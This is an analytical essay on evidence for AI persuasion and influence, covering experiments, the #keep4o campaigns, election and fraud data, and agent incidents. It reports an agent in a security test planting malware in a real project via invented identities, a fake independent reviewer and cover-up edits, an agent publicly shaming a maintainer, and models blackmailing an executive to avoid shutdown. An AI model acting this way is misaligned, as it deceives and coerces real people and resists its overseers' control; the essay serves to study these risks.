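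The agent didn't need tricks to shape decisions. Cornelißen reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

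Going along with the agent was reasonable, because neither answer was wrong and a busy analyst gains little by arguing. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Participants knew statistics but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts, so a specialist working on familiar data might give way less often. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

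The coin flip made the influence measurable, but an agent also favors some answers when it has no instructions. Cornelißen reports that one such agent chose the same five answers in 91% of test runs. If analysts in a hundred companies all use that agent, their reports may agree because of it, and a reader could mistake the agreement for a hundred independent opinions.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) gives more reason for confidence in experts. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the work into parts and checked the agent's output. The two studies are compatible, since checking can catch a mistake but won't reveal that the agent always favours one of two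 sound methods.

People without such training can make a clear mistake when a chatbot recommends it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund increased the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. The effect was just as large when participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had a clearly smaller effect.

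### Persuasion that nobody requested

In all these experiments except Iqbal's, the researchers told the AI what to promote or how to behave. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for it. They had five language models answer 40 questions from Reddit, on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, over several turns. Another model played the user in 15 styles, from argumentative to upset. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how people react to the replies.

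Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one of 40 persuasive techniques in all but three of 7,657 replies (99.96%) from models that had no instruction to persuade, and in 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. The figure for models is less alarming than it sounds, because the techniques include logical argument, evidence and encouragement, and a helpful answer can hardly avoid using at least one of these. A long reply also has more room for techniques than a short comment. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a reply doesn't mean that the reply would persuade anyone.

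Models used logical argument in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% for people. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience than models did. In the conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement may comfort someone who is struggling, but it can also confirm a harmful belief.

When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that invited the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. Persuasion is nearly always present, so a drop in these invitations might be a better sign that a model is pushing an aim than persuasion itself.

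### Handing over judgement

Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. People who delegate a task can still use their own judgement to decide what they want and check the result.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which users did hand over their judgement. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for three risks:

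- The user might come to hold a false picture of reality, for example because the AI confirms that neighbours are spying on them.
- The user might let the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether they are a good person.
- The user might let the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages that don't reflect what they value.

In one group of conversations, which lasted 50 to 100 exchanges or more, people asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote the exact messages, including emojis, and gave instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Users seemed to send the messages nearly unchanged and returned immediately for the next one. Some people who sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

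| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of a false picture of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a false picture of reality | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually done something against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

A rate of 0.018% is about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

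Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The classifiers' mistakes could make some figures too high. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might often have chosen "moderate" where a model chose "severe". Even small errors matter when events are rare, since wrongly marking 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%.

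A larger problem is that the records have no control group. Someone who copies a message from Claude might otherwise have copied one from a friend, or sent something worse. People in a crisis may use AI more because of the crisis. In the conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, users most often sought confirmation and built on it, and Claude endorsed their existing beliefs more often than it invented new ones. We can't determine from the records whether those people would have kept the same beliefs without an AI, or for how long. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how readily a model agrees and then track what users do, which would be unethical with people who are severely unwell.

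The same gap makes the trend hard to explain. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Newer models may have caused this, different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more.

Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to earn good ratings may unintentionally encourage such conversations. Good ratings also don't reliably show that advice is sound, since most participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment found even the manipulative advisers helpful.

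### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and circulated petitions to keep GPT-4o running. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying users, but announced in early 2026 that developers would lose access in February. The paper cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety concern, because a model tuned to their emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

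A model could influence people in this way without arguing for anything or planning to. If a company trained it to please people and they grew fond of it, it would become harder to switch off, even if it never mentioned being switched off.

But people also campaign for products that can't talk. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customer protests made the company bring the old one back within three months. Many complaints about GPT-4o were likewise ordinary objections to a changed product. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that some users had built their work around the model, while others saw it as a unique companion. Lai concludes that the loss of choice did much to turn private grievances into a collective protest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who had "cried all morning" and cites another who complained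 that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts, about 57,000, by subject. About 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company, 14.9% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and 10.9% were about petitions and other collective action. Anger at the company was therefore at least as common a subject as the model. Only people who cared enough to write are included, and one person can write hundreds of posts, so the posts don't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt this way.

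The users' own preference is enough to explain the campaigns, but the model probably helped create that preference. The AISI trial assigned warm chatbots at random, and the people who got one were sadder to lose it and keener to seek AI companionship later. Their earlier tastes can't explain that difference. Gausen's definition of influence includes getting people to feel something they otherwise wouldn't have, so by that definition GPT-4o influenced at least some of the campaigners. A popular recipe could also meet the definition, so meeting it doesn't show that the model tried to protect itself.

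With users' consent, OpenAI could search the chat records for such an attempt, looking for conversations in which GPT-4o brought up its own retirement or suggested a petition before the user did. Social media posts are the wrong place to look because they record users' public statements rather than what GPT-4o had said to them.

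## Evidence from elections, covert campaigns and fraud

OpenAI could search its own chat records for signs that a model steered its users, but everyone else has to look for AI's influence in election results, on social media and in crime figures. In November 2026, Tadepalli found no sign that models which beat expert persuaders in studies were having a comparable effect in politics or on social media. Fraud is a more promising place to look, because a fraudster can profit from just a few victims.

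### Why so little is visible

Tadepalli thinks the studies make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer for a long conversation and trust the AI by default, while a real canvasser first has to get people to listen. He adds that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That is the weakest part of his explanation, since chatbots also shifted views of presidential candidates. People who believe in a conspiracy theory are seldom indifferent to it, but in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which Linch cites, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

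Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He puts most weight on the difficulty of getting people's attention, which he expects to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. That limit matters much less for a chatbot that people already use every day.

Linch, who rates current AI below the median professional persuader, reaches a similar conclusion from his overall impression of the world, which he trusts more than the experiments. His definition of persuasion is much broader than the one used in the experiments, since it includes building relationships, capturing attention and founding new ideologies. A model could therefore win every debate in a study and still deserve his low rating. However, an overall impression of the world leaves out any influence that nobody noticed.

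Tadepalli's evidence from social media has the same gap. He mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and he doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may well be right about them, but he can judge only accounts that someone recognised as fake, and these are likely to be the least convincing.

A lack of evidence matters more when the influence would be easy to see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is changing people's political views on a large scale. If such an effect would show up nine times in ten, finding no sign of it should cut their estimate to about 9%. If it would show up only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The lack of evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that AI is swinging national elections by five or ten points, but hardly at all against the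 idea that it is running small, well-hidden campaigns.

### The covert trial on Reddit

One hidden campaign came to light because academics ran it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A poster whose view changes awards the successful comment a "delta". According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments, moderators and users objected only after the trial had ended.

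The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. One made a general argument. Another used guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which a second model had drawn from their earlier posts. The third imitated comments that had done well on the forum. They reported in a draft paper that 17% of the general comments, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of the imitations earned a delta, compared with 2.7% of comments by ordinary users. Linch puts the result at the 98th percentile of real users. Personalisation made almost no difference, as in the large British experiments on political opinions.

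Some of the accounts used false identities. Linch lists an AI that claimed to be a rape victim, one that posed as a trauma counsellor and one that posed as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications. Reddit's chief legal officer called the trial "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was taken down. Critics mainly objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the accounts hid that they were AIs and that the researchers had profiled people without asking.

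Linch considers the unethical trial more realistic than a consensual study because anyone using AI to manipulate people for harmful ends would also lie and act without consent. That is a fair point about the setting, but the success rates are hard to interpret for several reasons.

*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes deltas awarded for full reversals from those awarded when the poster only revises their position or concedes a good point. An 18% success rate could therefore include many people who kept most of their original opinion. The forum's posters have also asked strangers to change their minds, so they are easier to persuade than almost any other audience.

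The comparison with humans is also loose, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. Every AI comment was meant to win a delta, while an ordinary user may only want to make a joke or ask a question, so the low average for users doesn't measure how often people succeed when they try hard to persuade. And since some AI accounts invented a personal history, the trial can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of lies about who was making them.

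Linch also compares the trial with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments like those on the forum. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile in that test, and Linch takes the higher figure from the live trial as a sign that ordinary tests underestimate AI. But the two percentiles measure different things, and Chen and colleagues point out that people's ratings of how persuasive a message is seldom match its measured effect, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

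The trial is good evidence that undisclosed AI accounts could persuade some people on a public forum for months, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues tried to work out what it would cost a campaign to find an audience, which r/ChangeMyView already provided. They used a model by the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter first has to *receive* a message and can then *accept* or reject it. Most experiments measure only whether people accept the message.

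For the second step, the researchers ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper university fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a person or an AI.

For the first step, they bought adverts and counted how many people started a conversation. Dividing the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points gives the cost of persuading one voter. For example, a conversation on the survey site Prolific cost $2.39, so persuading one voter cost about $48 ($2.39 ÷ 0.05).

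| Channel | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through the same kind of advert plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon cites the published version of the study, which puts the range for chatbots at $48 to $75. Chatbots look cheaper in the headline comparison because Chen and colleagues openly assume that a video advert keeps only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess in their survey of experts.

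If the YouTube advert keeps 14% of its effect outside the survey, which is the experts' median guess, the ranking reverses. The advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost far more even if it kept all of its effect. If the chatbot also kept 14%, it would cost between about $340 and $530. Even if adverts keep only 1%, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least half to three-quarters of its effect, depending on the channel. It may keep more than a video does, because someone who types replies is paying attention. But the researchers noticed that people who came from Meta's adverts engaged less willingly with the chatbot than the survey participants did.

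A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who supports a policy a month later and otherwise wouldn't. Nobody checked how these people voted. The models are from 2024 and early 2025. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found newer models more persuasive than a campaign video, which would lower the chatbot's cost.

A campaign has to find enough people as well as pay to persuade them. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, even with the pessimistic 1%. Showing the Meta advert to 130 million Americans might produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. At $53 per supporter, that would cost around $3 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. But the estimate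 assumes that half the adults in the country would respond as readily as the first 8,253 people did to a university's advert.

Velez and colleagues had less success recruiting by email for their trial of quiet persuasion. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform and offered payment for weekly surveys. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, though many of the others probably never opened the email. The researchers asked for several months of use. A campaign that asked for ten minutes might do better, but it would also have to overcome people's suspicion of political messages.

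### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns spent heavily on AI in 2026, but mostly on adverts rather than conversation. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the adverts. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI.

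Tadepalli gives two reasons to think the adverts failed: campaigns admitted the adverts weren't very effective, and Republicans lost badly despite doing most of the spending. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had changed minds late in the race, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key contests. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the most frequently faked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

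The election results are much weaker evidence than they look. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts all advertising for the election above $7 billion by late October, so the $187 million spent on AI adverts was less than 3% of the total. If AI adverts were 10% more effective than ordinary ones, that $187 million would have had the same effect as about $206 million of ordinary advertising, and no poll could detect the effect of an extra $19 million in a contest of that size. We also can't observe how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and they might have lost by more.

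The adverts also differ from what the experiments tested. A campaign that uses AI to draw a fake scene still shows every viewer the same video, which can't answer objections. If such adverts fail, that is little evidence about whether a model can persuade one person by arguing with them for ten minutes.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes several firms that train chatbots to text voters in a candidate's style. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of them, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Others in the industry refuse to use the technology, and one executive warned that voters can lead a chatbot into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice.

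Few voters reply. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that about 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 people have a long conversation. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of people replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more, which is about two or three people in every 1,000.

These figures can be combined with the experiment on American voters, in which a chatbot shifted voting intentions by about 3 percentage points. If 20 people in every 1,000 had a conversation with the same effect, a campaign would gain 0.6 votes per 1,000 people. In a district with 300,000 voters, that is about 180 votes, assuming the campaign has every voter's phone number and the effect lasts until polling day. A few races are close enough for that to matter, but most campaigns would reach so few people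 that doubling the chatbot's skill would not change the result.

The figures come from Santalucia, who sells the service, and they count replies rather than changed votes. Some campaigns weren't mainly trying to change votes. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots so that more voters would feel listened to. The bots also record what people care about, which campaigns can use to write speeches and adverts. If that helps, the AI also influences voters in a way nobody could trace. Santalucia added that clients prefer not to talk about using the technology, so published accounts probably miss many of them.

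### State campaigns and extremist recruiters

Governments that try to influence people abroad have more reason than candidates to hide it, and more money to spend. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models. The first report described five operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Tadepalli considers these five hilariously ineffective. Several used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

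OpenAI rated each operation on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised to compare influence campaigns. A category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories cover campaigns that spread to other platforms, the mainstream press or celebrities, and category 6 covers those that provoke violence or a change of policy. None of the five operations rated above category 2.

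The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it persuades. Millions of people may share a crude fake to mock it, while a campaign aimed at 50 officials could stay in category 1 and still succeed. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects. It can't see groups that run openly available models on their own computers, and skilled operators are harder to catch than careless ones. The models in the first report are also old now. The report is therefore good evidence that access to a language model doesn't guarantee an audience, but weak evidence about the best-run operations of 2026.

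Researchers have had more success measuring how AI affects the supply of propaganda. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. AI let the site publish more, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Because the researchers showed participants the articles, the experiment didn't measure how many people the site reached or influenced on its own.

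AISI's examples of extremist groups that use AI to recruit have the same limitation. Posts, translations and chatbots are much easier to count than the recruits they bring in, because someone who joins a violent group after talking to its chatbot may already have been looking for the group. The experiment on conspiracy theories shows that an AI can weaken a fringe belief in a willing participant, but it would be unethical to test whether an AI can create a violent belief just as easily. A recruiter also needs very few successes, too few to show up in surveys or election results.

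### Fraud

Fraud leaves better records than recruitment, because victims lose money and some report it. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents in computing costs for each conversation, so 10,000 conversations would cost $500. Spending that much to win one vote would waste a campaign's money, but a fraudster who took $1,000 from one victim would double theirs. The fraudster also needs the victim to stay persuaded only until they pay.

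Controlled tests suggest that AI can already do some of the work of fraud as well as people can. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 101 participants were each sent one of four kinds of email. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails written by human experts got 54% to click, and so did emails that an AI personalised and wrote without help. AI-written emails that people had edited got 56%.

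With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The advantage over generic emails is much clearer. AI mainly saves labor, because an expert needs time to research each target, while a model can research thousands. The study's click rate doesn't generalize to other groups, though. In 2025, Reuters worked with Heiding to send AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Many people who click a link would also stop before typing in a password or sending money.

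Longer frauds depend on trust built over weeks, as when a supposed romantic partner recommends an investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of such operations. They concluded that 87% of the work is structured conversation that a model could take over, and that fraud groups already use language models widely.

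Twenty-two participants then chatted by text for a week with both a person and an AI, without being told which was which. At the end, each partner made a harmless request. The AI got 46% of participants to comply (about 10 people), and the human operators got 18% (about 4). Participants also trusted the AI more. The sample was very small, and agreeing to a harmless request is very different from handing over savings. The human operators were also not professional fraudsters, who might have done better. But unlike most of the political experiments, the study involved a relationship that lasted for days and measured what participants did at the end of it.

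Some individual losses clearly involved AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with apparent senior colleagues who were all AI-generated fakes. The fraudsters relied on copied faces and voices, not on a model that could argue better than a person.

National totals are much harder to link to AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, but sorted them by type of crime, not by whether the criminals had used AI. Reported losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT came out in 2022 than before. They rose by about 43% a year between 2019 and 2022, from $3.5 billion to $10.3 billion, before chatbots of this kind were in wide use, and by about 27% a year over the next two years.

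AI may have increased losses even though their growth slowed, because they might have levelled off without it. Cryptocurrency, the pandemic and changes in how many victims come forward also affect the totals. The figures for each category can also understate the losses a crime leads to. Phishing produced more complaints than any other crime in 2024 but only about $70 million in losses, probably because a stolen password often leads to a larger theft that the FBI counts under another heading.

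Asking victims whether AI was involved would help only a little. Some would blame AI for a message that a person wrote. Others would not know they had been talking to a model, and would report just a romance scam or a bad investment. Counts based on complaints will therefore tend to miss the cases where the AI passed most convincingly for a person.

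## Incident reports of agents that pressed or deceived people unprompted

An incident report can show whether a model would deceive or pressure people unasked, if it records both the agent's instructions and what the agent then did to people. Fraud figures don't show this, because in a fraud a person decides to deceive someone and the model helps. Most of the experiments don't show it either, because researchers gave the model its aim.

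### Why incidents don't give a rate

Like complaints about fraud, incident reports tend to miss the deceptions that work, so counting them doesn't give a rate.

Even when a company searches its own records, the incident rate it finds depends on which records it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. Anthropic first found three in about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and found nothing else as serious, which puts the rate at one in 120 million. The lower rate is hardly more reassuring, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts had passed an initial check for signs of internet access. In most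 of the rest, Claude probably couldn't have reached an outsider at all.

Those cases were also break-ins, in which the agent attacked computers. AISI's own incident involved deceiving people, but The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI observed no such deception in the earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on a security exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

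In the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words from the fictional exercise and found a real software project that happened to match. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent wrongly concluded that getting harmful code into this project would help it complete the exercise. The project was open source, so anyone could propose a change, but a maintainer had to approve it.

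The agent proposed a software fix with harmful code hidden in it. In messages that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent assured the maintainers that it had done "a quick self-review" and that the change was ready. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names. It sent five more messages through a file-transfer service. Two carried harmful files, and three urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

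Another user of the site became suspicious, ran some of the code in a sealed environment and posted a public warning that the change contained malware. The agent replied that nothing in the change "downloads or executes anything". It then used a second account to pose as an unconnected reviewer who had read the code and found no problem. It thanked that account for "the independent verification". The agent also complained, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

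The maintainer concluded that the code was malicious and refused it. By then the agent had edited its earlier posts to look harmless, described the harmful code as an accident and considered coming back under a new name. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, though the suspicious user's test had briefly given the agent access to the sealed environment.

The timing of the fake review is the best evidence that the agent meant to mislead. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". A smaller model wrote the summary, so the wording is not Mythos 5's own. The Record notes that this smaller model interrupted its summary at one point with a statement that it would not assist with plans involving this kind of deception, then resumed. AISI took this as further evidence that Mythos 5's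 reasoning was deceptive.

Many projects rely on a second opinion, and the agent tried to defeat that check by inventing a second person. A bystander who happened to look gave a real second opinion, but a small project with one tired maintainer might not have had such a bystander. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

### Did the agent choose to deceive?

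Nobody told Mythos 5 to lie, but AISI had created conditions that made lying more likely. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to saying that the agents went rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

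Her objection has some force even for the lies, since human security testers often deceive a client's staff to get into a building or a network. But the testers and the client agree beforehand whom the testers may deceive, and the maintainers had made no such agreement. The faulty instructions also don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI reports that in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told *Scientific American* that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken useful but unauthorised routes, even though the developers had strong financial reasons to prevent it.

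Mythos 5 may also have believed that the maintainers were characters in the exercise. That would make the episode more like bluffing in a game than fraud, but the model would still have sent false messages to real people.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

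The targets in the recreated exercise were simulated, so the model was right, but for bad reasons. Its answers to direct questions may also differ from what it considers during a task. Still, an agent that decides on poor evidence that people aren't real is dangerous to anyone it meets, even if its belief is sincere. Constantin reports that in the original incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking after hearing that its targets were real. Constantin also quotes Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers the same runs, as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

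For AISI's incident, unlike most, we know the total number of runs. The behaviour occurred in nine of 43, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, the margin of error would run from about 11% to 35%, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the exercise, and agents in later runs found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The figure also applies only to a hard security exercise with the filters off, so it doesn't measure how often an agent that books travel or answers customers would lie to someone.

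### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, outside any test, an account belonging to an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small change to speed up matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain the library, turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer.

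The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of "gatekeeping". In the post, quoted by 404 Media, the agent complained that he had closed the contribution "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything", but because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. According to The Decoder, the agent had researched his background before writing the post.

Shambaugh had refused the code because an AI offered it, so the post's central claim was roughly true. The pressure came from naming him in public and accusing him of bad motives. The AISI case was quite different, because the agent there invented people and lied about what its code did.

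Observers disagree about how much of this the agent did on its own. The Decoder says it acted independently, and Willison (2026), writing that week, thought it was autonomous enough to have responded to the refusal with the post. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that a social network for AI agents had turned out to be full of people pretending to be bots. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the agent's operator as unknown, but also lists a later post by Shambaugh titled "The Operator Came Forward".

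An operator's word alone can't settle whether an agent acted unprompted, because operators may blame the agent for an attack they ordered or exaggerate its independence to get attention. A full log of the operator's messages to the agent would be much better evidence. Even that might not settle it, because an operator can shape an agent's temperament without ordering any particular act. The database lists SOUL.md among the systems involved. This is a file in which users of OpenClaw, the software behind this agent, describe the character they want the agent to have. An instruction to stand up for itself, for example, could lead to an angry post weeks later without any further instructions.

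Shambaugh did not give in. In his account, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, he called the episode a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour outside a test, and worried that agents already in use could carry out blackmail threats. The Decoder reports that he also warned that such attacks could damage people's reputations when they apply for jobs. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it contained quotes that AI had fabricated.

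Under Kiener's account, the post doesn't count as coercion because it came after the refusal and attached no condition. That makes it a punishment rather than a threat. But because the post is public, it may work as a threat to the next maintainer, who now knows what might happen if they refuse.

Another agent got its work accepted in the same weeks without attacking anybody. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an account called Kai Gritun, which appeared on 1 February and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted several of them, including some for widely used software, without knowing it was an AI. The agent answered their technical comments and improved its work, then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its record.

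### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known coercion by an AI agent comes from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and replace it, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody had told Claude Opus 4 to do anything harmful, but according to The Decoder, it drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

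| Model | Share of runs with blackmail, as iAfrica reports |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% |

VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for the leading companies' models. But the researchers had written the story so that the models learned of the secret and the shutdown together, and according to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed that it had limited the models' choices to push them towards certain acts. The models could still have argued their case or accepted the decision, so the rates do show a willingness to threaten, but they don't show how often agents would face such a situation. If one agent in 100,000 ever did, a rate of 96% would mean about one blackmail attempt per 100,000 agents.

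The experiment also had no real victim, so it can't show whether blackmail by an AI would work. An executive who can switch off an agent before it sends another email has little reason to obey it, but someone who doesn't know where the agent is running or who runs it is in a weaker position. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of this kind in real use.

### What later models do

A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says the company has reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original blackmail tests. That progress may not extend beyond those tests, because the scenario is now famous. Developers know to train against it, and a model may recognise it and behave accordingly. The same post describes other failures, in which agents altered records, hid a change to code or steered a human co-worker, and a model that no longer blackmails fictional executives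 could still do any of these.

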